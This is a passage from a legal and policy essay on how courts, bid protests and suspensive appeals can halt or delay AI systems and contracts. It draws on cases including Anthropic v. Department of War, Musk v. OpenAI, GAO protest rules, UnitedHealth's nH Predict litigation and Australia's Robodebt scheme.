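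In August the California court noted that the government had obeyed the injunction for five months without identifying any harm from it. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the other designation stayed in force throughout and the military never faced the situation it had warned about. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical AI reserves control over lawful military uses. Thayer had filed a brief for the government's side in Washington. The objection is strongest for updates, which the department cannot easily inspect, and weakest for remote shutdown, since the government abandoned its claim that Anthropic could switch Claude off remotely.

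The deference that hurt Anthropic could also protect a military AI system from being halted. Someone who asked a court to stop the armed forces from using a dangerous model would face the same reluctance to manage military technology during a conflict, as the environmental groups did in *Winter*. That claimant would probably also lack the sales records a company could use as evidence, and would have to prove a harm that had not yet happened.

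### Requests to halt training, a product and a corporate change

Four other rulings show how courts apply the tests when asked to stop an AI developer. They are prominent examples, not a representative sample, so two grants out of six are not a reliable guide to the usual success rate.

| Case | What the claimant wanted to halt | Filing to order | Result | Already hard to reverse at the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
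| Anthropic v. Department of War, California | Government-wide ban and designation | 17 days | Granted | Lost contracts and deals |
| Anthropic v. Department of War, Washington | Exclusion from defence work | 30 days | Refused | The same losses, and cancelled defence contracts |
| Concord v. Anthropic | Training on song lyrics | 524 days | Refused | Several generations of trained models |
| Musk v. OpenAI | Change to a for-profit structure | 211 days | Refused | Little, since the change was still only planned |
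| Amazon v. Perplexity | AI agent shopping in Amazon accounts | 125 days | Granted, then put on hold | Completed visits and purchases |
| Consumer group v. Meta, Cologne | Training on public posts | About 11 days | Refused | Little, since training had not begun |

**Concord v. Anthropic** was by far the slowest. Concord, Universal and other music publishers sued in Tennessee on 18 October 2023, alleging that Anthropic had copied their song lyrics to train Claude. The case moved to California in June 2024, and the publishers renewed their request for an injunction that August. Around the end of the year, Anthropic agreed with the publishers to keep its filters against reproducing lyrics, which left the dispute over training. Judge Eumi Lee denied the injunction on 25 March 2025. She found the request too vague, partly because the list of songs kept growing, and was not persuaded that the publishers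 would suffer harm that money could not repair.

By then Anthropic had released Claude 3, 3.5 and 3.7, and an order about future training would have left them all in place. Still, Lee's view that money was an adequate remedy is plausible for copyright owners, who sell licences for a living. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a separate case over pirated books. Money would be a less adequate remedy for a singer who objects to any use of her songs, or for people whose private messages are in the training data.

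**Musk v. OpenAI** came closest to testing the difference between *Winter* and the formula. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit, sued in federal court on 5 August 2024. In late November he asked for an injunction that would, among other things, stop the company from converting to a for-profit structure. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused on 4 March 2025, 95 days after he asked. She considered it roughly a toss-up whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust, but accepted that if they had, using the charity's money for the conversion would cause serious and irreparable harm.

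With P at about one half, the formula favors granting the halt if Musk's side faced the larger irreparable harm. *Winter* does not allow it, because the plaintiff must show that success is likely and even odds are not enough. The judge refused the halt while OpenAI's restructuring was still easy to prevent, and offered a fast trial on the central claims in autumn 2025, which was later moved to spring 2026. OpenAI did not have to wait for the trial. It changed its plan in May 2025 so that the nonprofit would keep control, and completed the restructuring on 28 October, months before the trial. After that, the change was hard to undo, because a full reversal would have meant undoing the rights of investors and employees who held shares in the new company.

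**Amazon v. Perplexity** concerned Comet, a web browser whose AI agent can log in to a customer's Amazon account and buy things. Amazon sued on 4 November 2025, about four months after Comet's launch. On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney found that Perplexity was likely breaking computer-access laws by entering customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. She ordered Perplexity to keep its agent out of those accounts and to destroy the data it had collected there. She then delayed the order for a week to allow an appeal, and the Ninth Circuit put the order on hold.

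Timing was less of a problem here than in the other cases. Perplexity controls the agent and could stop sending it to Amazon at any time, and past purchases were mostly harmless. Amazon had its own server records, so it did not need to wait for a leak or an audit. But a single appeal kept the injunction from taking effect.

**The Cologne ruling** was the only one of the four on a request filed ahead of a fixed start date. In April 2025 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, announced that from 27 May it would train AI on adult users' public posts in the EU unless they objected. The consumer organisation of North Rhine-Westphalia, a German state, applied for an urgent injunction in mid-May. The Higher Regional Court of Cologne heard the case on 22 May and refused the injunction the next day, four days before training was due to start.

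To rule quickly, the judges made only a summary assessment of the law. They concluded that Meta had a legitimate interest in using the posts, that its safeguards and the right to object sufficiently protected users, and that the plan did not breach the EU's rules for large digital platforms. German procedure allowed no further appeal in the urgent case. The consumer group could still bring a full lawsuit, but it would probably last well beyond 27 May. If a later court disagreed, it could order Meta to stop using the posts in new training, but removing what an existing model had already learned from them would be much harder.

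## Does a bid protest stop an AI contract in time?

Anthropic had to ask two courts for relief because neither of its lawsuits automatically suspended anything. A company that loses a competition for a federal contract can often get an automatic suspension. It does this by filing a bid protest, a formal objection to how the agency chose the winner, with the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. If the company meets a short deadline, the agency must pause the contract until GAO rules, normally for no more than 100 days, and nobody weighs the harm to each side first.

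Agencies buy many AI systems through such contracts, so the rule could keep a badly chosen system from going into use. But Congress wrote it to protect competition between suppliers, which limits how much it can help anyone else.

### From protest to decision

Under the Competition in Contracting Act of 1984, only an actual or prospective bidder with a direct economic interest in the contract may file a protest, so a patients' group worried about a hospital algorithm cannot file one. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for federal contract disputes, sets out the rest of the procedure in *Life Science Logistics, LLC v. United States* (2026).

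GAO must notify the agency within one day of receiving a protest. The agency may not award the contract while the protest is pending. If it has already awarded the contract, it may not let work begin and must suspend any work under way.

After an award, the stay applies only if the company protests within 10 days of the award or within 5 days of a debriefing, whichever is later, according to SmallGovCon's *Federal Circuit Refuses to Apply Stricter Injunctive Relief Test to GAO Stays*. In a debriefing, the agency explains to a losing bidder why it lost. The debriefing extends the deadline only if the law requires it and the bidder asked for it. The agency must also receive GAO's notice of the protest within the same period, so a company that files on the last afternoon can lose the stay even though GAO still hears its protest.

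GAO then has 100 days to decide. If a company protests nine days after the award, the work stops on about day 10, but the ruling may not come until day 109. The ruling is a recommendation, which agencies nearly always follow.

The agency can override the stay. A senior procurement official must find in writing that performance is in the best interests of the United States, or that urgent and compelling circumstances will not permit waiting, and must inform GAO. Before an award, the official can rely only on urgency. GAO cannot prevent an override, as the Congressional Research Service (2009) noted, so the protester has to go to the Court of Federal Claims, a trial court in Washington that hears claims against the government.

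### What protesters obtain

In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, GAO (2025) received 1,688 cases, 6 per cent fewer than the year before. All were protests except for 71 claims for costs and requests for reconsideration. GAO decided every protest within 100 days. It decided 380 on the merits and sustained 53 of those, or 14 per cent.

That rate understates what protesters achieve, because many agencies change course before GAO rules. They may evaluate the bids again, for example, or rewrite the requirements. Counting these cases, protesters obtained some relief in roughly 870 protests, or 52 per cent of those GAO closed. In about 800 of them, the agency acted on its own. Relief usually means another chance at the contract, and the protester may lose again.

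The 2025 figures are close to those for other recent years except 2023, when GAO's sustain rate was 31 per cent. *Annual GAO Bid Protest Statistics* (Bleicher, Broder and colleagues, 2025) attributes that year's surge in filings to one large procurement that drew many protests.

GAO kept its record of timely decisions in fiscal year 2026, but it had extended the deadlines for 249 cases by up to 43 days. Those cases were open when it closed for 43 days in October and November 2025 because Congress had not funded it. A stay lasts as long as the protest, so some contracts could have been on hold for as long as 143 days.

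A company that files too late to trigger an automatic stay can win its protest and still get almost nothing. The Air Force required bidders for portable satellite terminals to have their equipment certified by the time they submitted proposals. It chose iGov, whose modified terminal was not certified, for about $180 million. A rival, ATP Gov, had offered a certified terminal for about $300 million. ATP protested more than five days after its debriefing, so no stay applied and iGov kept working.

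GAO sustained the protest in December 2024 and recommended that the Air Force evaluate the proposals again or start a new competition. The Air Force admitted the error but refused, arguing that ending iGov's order, by then several months old, would be too costly and slow. It had waited more than a month after the ruling to raise this objection, and GAO noted that the delay had made the problem worse. The Air Force agreed to pay ATP's costs of filing and pursuing the protest, but not the cost of preparing its proposal. GAO said ATP was left with "no effective relief".

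Because the Air Force bought on terms it had not announced, it never found out what a fair competition would have produced. The product it was getting was cheaper and more capable, but ATP had told GAO that it would have offered a better terminal if it had known that certification could come later.

### When an agency overrides the stay

Life Science Logistics stored emergency medicines and supplies for the government in a warehouse serving the Washington region. When its contract ran out, the General Services Administration (GSA) chose a competitor, IQS, and chose it again after further protests and new rounds of bidding. Life Science Logistics protested the third award on 20 November 2023. GSA overrode the stay on 7 December, citing both urgency and the national interest.

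The company sued six days later. The Court of Federal Claims declared the override arbitrary eight days after that, meaning the agency had not given a rational basis for it. On 27 February 2024, 99 days after the protest, GAO ruled for the company and GSA withdrew the override.

After GSA withdrew the override, the government continued the appeal it had filed on 17 February, because the same question would arise in later disputes. It argued that a company challenging an override should also have to pass the four-factor test for an injunction. The Federal Circuit rejected this on 15 April 2026. Congress had made the stay automatic, so a protester does not have to prove irreparable harm to get one. The National Law Review's *Federal Circuit Clarifies Standard for CICA Stay Overrides* (2026) explains that if courts demanded that proof after an override, an agency could shift the burden to the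 protester by overriding on weak grounds. A protester now needs to show only that the override was arbitrary. If it succeeds, the stay resumes without a further order.

The appeal took more than two years, and by then the contract dispute was long over. The Federal Circuit agreed to decide the appeal because litigating an override of the stay through an appeal within 100 days is "unrealistic, if not impossible". In practice, a protester gets one hearing before a trial judge while the stay still matters.

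That hearing is mostly about the agency's written reasons. Judges often use questions from *Reilly's Wholesale Produce*, a 2006 case: what would go wrong if the stay remained, whether the agency had alternatives, how the costs of proceeding compare with the benefits, and how an override would affect fair competition. Wifcon, a website on federal contracting, quotes a judge who considered these questions useful but not binding.

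Two agencies met this standard in 2026. In *Threat Tec*, the Army had given another company a temporary contract without competition, and overrode the stay to keep a mission running. In February, the court refused to restore the stay, according to Pillsbury's *Automatic Stay, Manual Override*. Threat Tec had submitted its sworn evidence too late and had not shown that it was eligible for the type of contract the Army used. The judge also found the Army's reasons for the override rational.

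*Active Deployment Systems* concerned temporary buildings for training federal law enforcement officers. The company protested on 16 March 2026, and the training agency overrode the stay two days later. The agency had to house 500 more trainees a day and had found hotels and short-term rentals unsuitable. The court accepted this reasoning, according to Pub K Group's *COFC Rejects Protester’s Attempt to Enjoin Agency’s Override of CICA Stay*.

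The timing also hurt the protester, Active Deployment Systems. The buildings had to be finished by 1 May, but GAO had until 24 June to rule. The company learned of the override on 19 March and sued 14 days later, after a third of the remaining construction time had passed. The judge accepted that the construction would be hard to reverse but gave this harm less weight because the company had waited.

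Both protesters would probably still have lost under the Federal Circuit's ruling. It removes the need to prove irreparable harm, but the judges in both cases had found the override rational. SmallGovCon, a blog by lawyers for small contractors, welcomed the ruling but noted that agencies already have little difficulty overriding a stay when they need to. A military or border agency buying AI could point to similar operational needs, so the stay is weakest for some of the uses that most worry critics of AI. Still, the agency must put its reasons in writing, and a judge can review them within days.

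### AI contracts that escape the stay

The most important limit is on who may complain. In January 2021, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images, hired CACI to build a system including computer vision, software that recognises objects in pictures. Percipient.ai sold a computer-vision product but could not supply the whole system, so it did not bid. It later accused the agency of letting CACI develop new software without giving products already on the market the consideration that federal law requires.

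Percipient sued in the Court of Federal Claims in January 2023. The trial judge dismissed the case, and a panel of the Federal Circuit revived it in 2024. In August 2025 the full court held that Percipient could not sue, because only an actual or prospective bidder for the contract itself is an interested party, and a possible subcontractor is not, even if it has a product to sell and money at stake. It took more than two and a half years to settle who could sue, and the court never decided whether the agency had broken the law. GAO's statute defines an interested party in nearly the same words. The people whom a government AI system monitors or scores are even further from qualifying than a possible subcontractor.

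The choice of forum also matters, because only protests at GAO bring an automatic stay, according to the Congressional Research Service's *GAO Bid Protests*. Amazon went to the Court of Federal Claims instead when it lost JEDI, a contract worth up to $10 billion to provide the US military with a common cloud computing system, partly for use with AI. The Department of Defense chose Microsoft on 25 October 2019, and Amazon sued four weeks later, alleging errors in the evaluation and interference by President Trump.

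The department agreed to do only preparatory work until 11 February 2020, which gave the court time to consider an injunction. On 13 February, 83 days after the suit, Judge Patricia Campbell-Smith ordered the work to stop. She found that the department had probably misjudged one part of Microsoft's price proposal. She also required Amazon to post a $42 million bond, a form of security that GAO does not require.

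The injunction Amazon won came early enough to keep the military from moving its data to Microsoft's system under the contract, which would have been hard to undo. But the injunction had no end date. The department re-evaluated the bids and chose Microsoft a second time, and the litigation continued until July 2021, when the department cancelled the contract, saying its needs had changed. It signed replacement contracts with four companies in December 2022, more than three years after the original award. The military waited years for a common cloud, and no court made a final ruling on whether the award was lawful.

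Other AI purchases fall outside the ordinary protest rules. The Defense Department often buys new technology through "other transaction" agreements, which Congress freed from most procurement law to attract companies that dislike government paperwork. In 2025 it made such agreements for prototypes with OpenAI and Anthropic, each worth up to $200 million. GAO generally reviews only whether an agency may use such an agreement, not whether it chose the best supplier. Judges of the Court of Federal Claims have disagreed about which of these agreements they can review.

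An agency can also follow a prototype with a much larger production agreement without a new competition, if it competed the prototype agreement and the prototype succeeded. A rival that ignores a small pilot may therefore miss its only chance to compete. GAO can still sustain a protest if the agency did not meet the legal conditions for a follow-on award. In 2018 it sustained Oracle's protest against an Army cloud agreement with REAN Cloud, originally worth up to $950 million, because the prototype agreement had not provided for follow-on production and the prototype was unfinished.

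Even when the stay applies, GAO examines whether the agency followed procurement law and its own published requirements. GAO most often sustained protests in 2025 because an agency had judged the technical merits or price unreasonably or wrongly rejected a proposal. An unsafe AI system can pass this review if the agency bought it fairly. A safety fault becomes a ground for protest when the agency has made safety a condition of the competition, as the Air Force did with certification. If an agency required bidders to submit independent test results before the award and then ignored that requirement, competing bidders would have both a reason and a right to object.

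The stay can also prolong harm. While it holds back the new contract, the agency may extend the old one. If the old contract covers a faulty AI system that the new one would replace, the protest can keep the faulty system in use.

### Do incumbents protest to buy time?

A company that loses the renewal of a contract it already holds has a reason to protest, because it may keep earning money under a temporary extension, called a bridge contract, while the stay lasts. Washington Technology's *Incumbents face new risks in filing bid protests under 2026 NDAA* (2025) reports that many people in the industry believe incumbents protest for this reason, but it does not say whether the belief is true. The article also attributes protests to poor debriefings, since a company that gets no proper explanation may protest to find out why it lost.

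A company can profit from a delay and still be right about the award, so motive is a poor test of a protest's merit. Life Science Logistics was the incumbent, and it ran the warehouse under a bridge contract while the competition dragged on. It protested three times, and GAO sustained the last protest.

Three lawyers at Covington & Burling, which represents contractors, argue in *Bid protest system working as intended, GAO data shows* (Washington Technology, 2025) that the 2025 figures show no wave of frivolous protests. GAO's caseload has also fallen by 39 per cent since 2016. A 2018 RAND Corporation study found that companies had protested fewer than 0.3 per cent of Defense Department contracts. Protests therefore seem unlikely to be slowing government purchasing in general, although a single protest can delay a very large contract.

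These figures are weaker evidence about tactical filing. The recent fall in GAO protests probably reflects a drop in the number of contracts awarded in 2025, according to Covington's *GAO's Annual Bid Protest Report Fiscal Year 2025* (2025), and SmallGovCon's *2025 GAO Bid Protest Report* notes that protests in the Court of Federal Claims rose. The 52 per cent success rate is ambiguous too, because agencies do not have to report why they change course. An agency may have made a mistake, or it may find giving the protester something quicker than waiting 100 days for a decision.

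Congress has nevertheless made some protests riskier. The annual defence act signed on 18 December 2025 requires the Defense Department to let its contracting officers withhold up to 5 per cent of an incumbent's payments under a bridge contract or extension. Harrison (2026) explains in *Section 875 of the FY2026 NDAA* that the incumbent loses this money only if GAO dismisses its protest and has found that it lacked any reasonable legal or factual basis. The House of Representatives had first proposed making incumbents hand over their profits after a dismissal, according to *FY2026 NDAA Aims to Bolster Commercial Acquisition, Reduce Bid Protests*.

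This may change little. Suppose a bridge contract pays an incumbent $30 million during a stay, and 8 per cent of that is profit. The incumbent earns $2.4 million and can forfeit at most $1.5 million, so even a baseless protest leaves it $900,000 before legal fees. On a $3 million bridge contract, the same percentages would leave $90,000, which might not cover the legal fees, so the penalty would deter small companies more than large ones. GAO can also dismiss a baseless protest well before day 100, which reduces both the profit and the forfeiture.

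In *The 5 Percent Squeeze*, Bartolanzo and Dolman warn that the provision could discourage legitimate protests. Pillsbury recounts that GAO had earlier opposed a broader plan to charge losing protesters standard amounts, because it thought fixed benchmarks would distribute the costs unfairly. The new penalty has not yet been tested in practice. The Defense Department missed its June 2026 deadline without proposing a rule, according to PilieroMazza's *Loser Pays*, although GSA already wants to extend the penalty to civilian agencies.

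### Suspension in the EU and the UK

EU law starts the pause earlier, with a standstill period before the contract is signed. After choosing a winner for a contract above certain values, a public authority must normally wait at least 10 days before signing, or longer if it did not notify the bidders electronically. If a bidder asks an independent review body during that time, or at any later point before signing, to examine the award, the authority may not sign until that body has ruled on the challenge, or at least on whether to continue the suspension.

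National law sets most of the timetable. In Germany, a procurement tribunal normally has five weeks to decide, and the authority must also wait out the two-week appeal period. The tribunal can allow an earlier award if the public interest in proceeding outweighs the advantages of waiting. Unlike an American agency, the German authority cannot lift the suspension on its own.

An authority that ignores the standstill also risks losing the contract. A review body can declare the contract ineffective if the breach kept a bidder from challenging the award in time and the authority broke other procurement rules that affected the bidder's chances of winning. This gives the winning supplier a reason to insist on waiting.

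The UK took its system from the EU, but the Procurement Act 2023, in force since February 2025, changed it. The standstill lasts eight working days, and the contract is automatically suspended only if a bidder starts a claim and notifies the authority during that period. Under the earlier rules, it was suspended whenever a bidder started a claim before the authority had signed. A company that needs longer to gather evidence now has to ask a judge to suspend the contract.

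| | US protest to GAO | EU rules | UK Procurement Act 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause if nobody complains | Generally none | At least 10 days | 8 working days |
| Trigger for the suspension | Protest within the deadline | Request for review before signing | Claim and notice during the standstill |
| What must wait | Award or work | Signing | Signing |
| Who can end it early | The agency, subject to a court challenge | The review body | The court |
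| Time limit on the suspension | 100 days | Depends on national law | None fixed |

British judges often lift the suspension. Under the earlier rules, they did so in most reported cases in which an authority asked, usually because money could compensate the losing bidder if it won at trial. In June 2022, for instance, the High Court let the Gambling Commission award the National Lottery licence to Allwyn despite a challenge by Camelot, which had run the lottery since 1994. Reported cases leave out disputes in which the authority agreed to wait or gave up, so judges probably lift a smaller share of suspensions overall.

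The 2023 Act replaced the general test for injunctions with a list of considerations. Judges must now consider the public interest in awarding contracts lawfully and in avoiding delay, and suppliers' interests, including whether damages would be adequate. It is too early to tell whether they will lift fewer suspensions. The older approach had a serious weakness for AI contracts, because damages can repay a losing bidder for lost profits but do nothing for a person whom the winner's system wrongly flags for fraud.

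### Which features made the stays effective

The automatic suspension is most valuable because it stops work before either side has proved its case. In *ATP Gov*, a missed deadline let work go on for months, and the Air Force then cited that work as its reason for refusing the remedy. In *Life Science Logistics*, GSA abandoned its override of the suspension after GAO's ruling. The two contracts differed in many ways, so the comparison alone can't establish why the outcomes differed, but the Air Force's own explanation clearly ties its refusal to the work already done.

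The 100-day limit makes it reasonable to suspend a contract without proof. A wrongful stop delays the agency by about three months at most, unless GAO closes or the agency faces another protest after a new award. The JEDI injunction had a better basis than the mere filing of a protest, because a judge had found probable error, but it lasted almost 17 months. Some AI developers release new models every few months, so an agency that waits that long may end up arguing about an outdated product.

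Overrides are harder to assess, because an agency sometimes has an urgent need. The main weakness of the American arrangement is that an official with a stake in the outcome makes the decision. The requirement for written reasons and the chance of a ruling within about a week partly offset this, if the protester can afford to sue immediately. In Germany an independent tribunal decides before the authority can proceed, which protects the challenger better but makes a true emergency harder to handle. British experience suggests that if the judge may lift the suspension because the challenger can be paid later, an automatic stop can become a few weeks' delay before an ordinary injunction hearing.

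All three systems rely on a losing bidder to notice the problem and pay for the challenge. This works well when the bidder's interest matches the public's, as when an agency buys an uncertified product. It fails when every bidder offers the same unsafe feature, when only one company bids, or when the harm appears after the protest period closes. The people an AI system affects would need their own right to trigger a suspension and a reviewer with authority to consider safety.

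## Who bears the wait while an appeal is pending?

People whom an AI system scores or monitors cannot file a bid protest, but they can often appeal against a decision about themselves. A company can appeal when a regulator orders it to stop, and so can neighbours when a regulator lets a company build. The appellant has to live with the decision until the appeal is over, unless the appeal has suspensive effect. Suspensive effect puts the decision on hold, so the other side bears the wait instead.

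### Welfare payments that continue until a hearing

In 1968, twenty New Yorkers sued because officials had cut off their welfare payments, or were about to, without notice or a hearing. The city then gave recipients seven days to ask a senior official to review their file. They could send a written statement but could not appear in person. If the official agreed with the caseworker, payments stopped at once, and a full hearing came only afterwards. State rules required a hearing within 10 working days of a request and a decision within another 12, but the officials conceded that they missed these limits. Recipients who won at the hearing received the payments that had been withheld.

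In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that repaying missed welfare benefits later was not enough. A person on welfare has nothing else to live on, so stopping the money during a dispute "may deprive an eligible recipient of the very means by which to live". Someone looking for food and rent money also has less time to fight the case, so the wait makes a wrong decision less likely to be corrected.

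The state therefore has to hold a hearing before it stops the payments. It must explain its reasons before the hearing, let the recipient speak and question opposing witnesses, and appoint a decision-maker who took no part in the original decision. The hearing can be informal, and a state can skip it if it keeps paying until the full hearing. An agency that used software to choose whose payments to stop would have the same duties, and it could not explain its reasons by citing a score that nobody at the agency understood.

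The majority accepted that the state would rarely recover money paid to ineligible people while they waited, and expected the state to limit the loss by holding hearings quickly. Justice Hugo Black objected in dissent that the government would have to keep paying money it had never owed, even in cases of fraud. He also predicted that agencies would investigate applicants more thoroughly before approving them. If he was right, the rule shifts some of the wait to new applicants, who receive no payments in the meantime.

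In 1976 the Court refused to extend the rule to disability benefits, as Constitutional Law Reporter's *Mathews v Eldridge Clarifies Due Process Requirements in Administrative Proceedings* explains. The Court weighed the recipient's interest, the risk of error and the burden of more procedure. A final decision typically took more than a year, but the Court considered a hearing after the cut-off sufficient because disability benefits do not depend on poverty and officials decide mostly from medical records. Congress later let people whose benefits end on medical grounds choose to keep them during an appeal, but they may have to repay the money if they lose.

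### Medicare patients who lose cover first

Medicare is the American government's health insurance, mainly for people over 65. Many of them join a private Medicare Advantage plan, which can decide that a patient no longer needs care in a nursing facility. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth uses a program called nH Predict, which predicts how many days of care a patient will need by comparing the patient with about six million others.

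Gene Lokken, aged 91, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. Potter (2026), a former insurance executive who now criticises the industry, writes in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New* that UnitedHealth covered about 19 days of his rehabilitation. His family then paid for nearly a year of care, until he died.

A patient in this position normally gets two days' notice and can ask an independent reviewer for a fast decision, usually due by the end of the day after the reviewer has the necessary records. Requesting this review does not extend the cover. If the reviewer agrees with the insurer, the patient must pay for the care or leave while pursuing slower appeals. The Medicare patient therefore carries the risk of error from the day the cover ends, whereas under *Goldberg* the state carries that risk and the welfare recipient keeps the money.

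Few patients appeal. In their lawsuit against UnitedHealth, Lokken's estate and other patients allege that about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed against nH Predict denials, and that about 90 per cent of those appeals succeeded. Potter also reports that insurers refused 3.2 million requests for advance approval of treatment across all Medicare Advantage plans in 2023. Patients appealed against about 12 per cent of these refusals and won more than 80 per cent of the appeals. The table shows both sets of figures per 10,000 denials.

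| Per 10,000 denials | All Medicare Advantage, 2023 | nH Predict, as alleged |
|---|---|---|
| Appealed | 1,200 | 20 |
| Reversed | more than 960 | 18 |
| Never appealed | 8,800 | 9,980 |

These success rates do not show how many of the unchallenged denials were wrong, because patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal. But if only a fifth were wrong, there would be 1,760 uncorrected mistakes in the first column and 1,996 in the second, more than the 960 and 18 that appeals corrected.

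UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), from the US District Court for the District of Minnesota, cites a Senate investigation that found the company's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and the program in 2019. The increase does not prove that the program caused wrong denials, but internal documents give a more specific reason for concern. According to Potter, naviHealth set a target in 2023 of keeping stays within 1 per cent of the predicted days, and staff who missed it risked discipline.

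The patients sued on 14 November 2023. The law normally requires patients to finish every stage of the Medicare appeals process before suing, and none of them had. In February 2025, 15 months later, Judge John Tunheim waived this requirement because they had suffered irreparable injury and further appeals would be futile, as Snowbeck reported in *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*. The judge dismissed several claims but let two continue, both based on the insurer's promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions.

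UnitedHealth then asked to limit the first stage of evidence-gathering to the named patients. The court refused, and on 9 March 2026 it ordered the company to hand over documents on how nH Predict works and why the company built it, but not its source code. In May the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for asking to represent all affected patients, and a trial-ready date of about 6 December 2027.

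Even those dates may have slipped. On 1 September 2026 the court let UnitedHealth add a defence that restricts challenges to prices filed with a regulator. The patients had objected in their *Memorandum of Law in Opposition* (2026) that the company could have raised it in 2023. In the *Scheduling Order* (2026), the judge extended one deadline and told both sides to propose new dates for the others.

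None of these rulings restricts the use of nH Predict. In August 2026, UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026) listed five estates among the eight plaintiffs. Three of those estates replaced patients who were suing in their own names in February 2025 and have since died.

### Robodebt and the appeals that changed nothing

An appeal that suspends a decision protects only the person who files it. Such appeals can achieve little when the same error affects hundreds of thousands of people, as it did in Australia's robodebt scheme, which used automated data-matching to claim money back from welfare recipients.

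Benefits depended on what a person had earned in each fortnight. Robodebt instead took annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in six months of work and correctly claimed benefits for the other six. Averaging assigned A$1,000 of income to each of the 26 fortnights, including the 13 in which the person earned nothing, and so produced a debt the person did not owe.

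The scheme began in 2015 and faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry. On 8 March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, gave the first of five decisions explaining why the debts were unlawful. The inquiry found 424 cases in which the tribunal had rejected income averaging, a minister said in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*.

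The government neither appealed against Carney's decisions nor followed them in other cases. The Canberra Times explained that an appeal to the tribunal's second tier would have made the reasoning public. By accepting each defeat, the government could keep raising debts solely from averaged income against everyone else. It did not stop until November 2019, 32 months after Carney's first decision.

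By then the harm was widespread. *Accountability and justice*, an Australian Senate report, estimated that the government had raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people and pursued some 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000. Yet the tribunal dealt with only 0.05 per cent of the unlawful debts, according to the University of Sydney (2023).

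In 2020 the government settled a class action over Robodebt and reduced the debts to zero, but refunds could not reverse the suicides that the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) linked to the scheme. Suspending every debt under appeal would have helped the few people who appealed, but the other 99.95 per cent needed the government to stop using the method once the tribunal had repeatedly rejected it. Several of the commission's 57 recommendations aim to prevent officials from ignoring tribunal decisions like these again.

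### Companies that appeal against a stop order

When a company appeals a regulator's order to stop an activity, suspensive effect lets the company continue while the appeal is pending. Under German administrative law, an objection or lawsuit normally suspends an official order. The authority can prevent this by ordering immediate enforcement, but it must explain in writing why the public interest or another party's overriding interest requires it. The company can then ask a court to restore the suspension. Statutes also remove suspensive effect for whole classes of orders, including those under German telecommunications law.

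In the EU, by contrast, a company that challenges a decision of the European Commission, the EU's executive, in court has to obey the decision in the meantime unless it persuades the court to suspend it. The test for suspension is broadly similar to the American test for a stay.

Whether an appeal suspends the order affects a company's reasons to appeal. Suppose a company earns €1 million a month from an AI system and an appeal takes a year. If the appeal suspends the order, even a hopeless case preserves €12 million in revenue, before costs. If it doesn't, a company with a good case loses that revenue while it waits and may never recover it. A German authority can narrow this gap by ordering immediate enforcement when a system looks dangerous, but it must notice the danger and defend its reasons in court.

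American law also leaves many stop orders in force during a challenge. A well-known dispute over one followed the explosion of the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, which killed 11 workers in April 2010. On 28 May the Interior Department banned drilling in water deeper than 500 feet for six months. Hornbeck, which supplied ships to the industry, sued with other service companies. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana's *Order and Reasons* (2010) blocked the ban on 22 June, 25 days after it began. Judge Martin Feldman objected to a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters", because the department had assumed that every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that failed.

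The companies gained little from this quick victory. On 8 July the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit refused to reinstate the ban, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Hornbeck Offshore Servs. v. Salazar* (2010). Four days later the department withdrew the ban and issued another. The new ban referred to drilling equipment instead of water depth but had much the same effect, and it lasted until October. The court dismissed the appeal over the first ban as moot, without deciding whether the second one violated the injunction.

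Feldman held the department in contempt in February 2011. The appeals court reversed that ruling by two votes to one on 9 April 2013, according to Winston & Strawn's *Hornbeck Offshore Services Decision* (2013). Perez explains that the court read the injunction as covering only the first ban, so the companies also lost an award of more than $500,000 in legal fees. A regulator can still have the power to issue a new order after a court blocks an earlier one.

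Perez cites a legal study that found that roughly 60,000 Gulf Coast jobs disappeared, deepwater permits fell by about 71 per cent, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. The moratorium probably did not cause all of this, because the oil spill itself also damaged the region. In September 2010 the government estimated the moratorium's temporary effect at 8,000 to 12,000 jobs. Even this lower estimate is a large loss to impose on workers whose employers had not caused the accident.

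The department also had a serious argument for a broad stop. Oil was still flowing when Feldman ruled, and nobody yet knew exactly why the safety equipment had failed. Checking each rig would have taken time, and another could have exploded in the meantime. A regulator deciding whether to stop all AI agents after one had caused a disaster would face the same choice. It could limit the harm from a mistake by starting with a broad ban and quickly exempting systems that passed a relevant test.

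### The turbines at xAI's data centre

Neighbours usually want an appeal to suspend a permit, so that a company cannot build or pollute while the appeal is pending. In Memphis, Tennessee, xAI began operating before there was a permit to suspend. It opened its South Memphis data centre in June 2024 and installed 35 gas turbines to power it, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Memphis health leaders grant air permit for xAI data center* (2025). Gas turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog.

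The Center, which represents opponents of the project, says xAI needed permits from the start. More than 30 of the turbines were temporary units that ran under a 364-day exemption, according to the Memphis newspaper Tri-State Defender. The county health department granted a permit on 2 July 2025 for 15 permanent turbines with equipment to reduce emissions, and said xAI had met all applicable rules.

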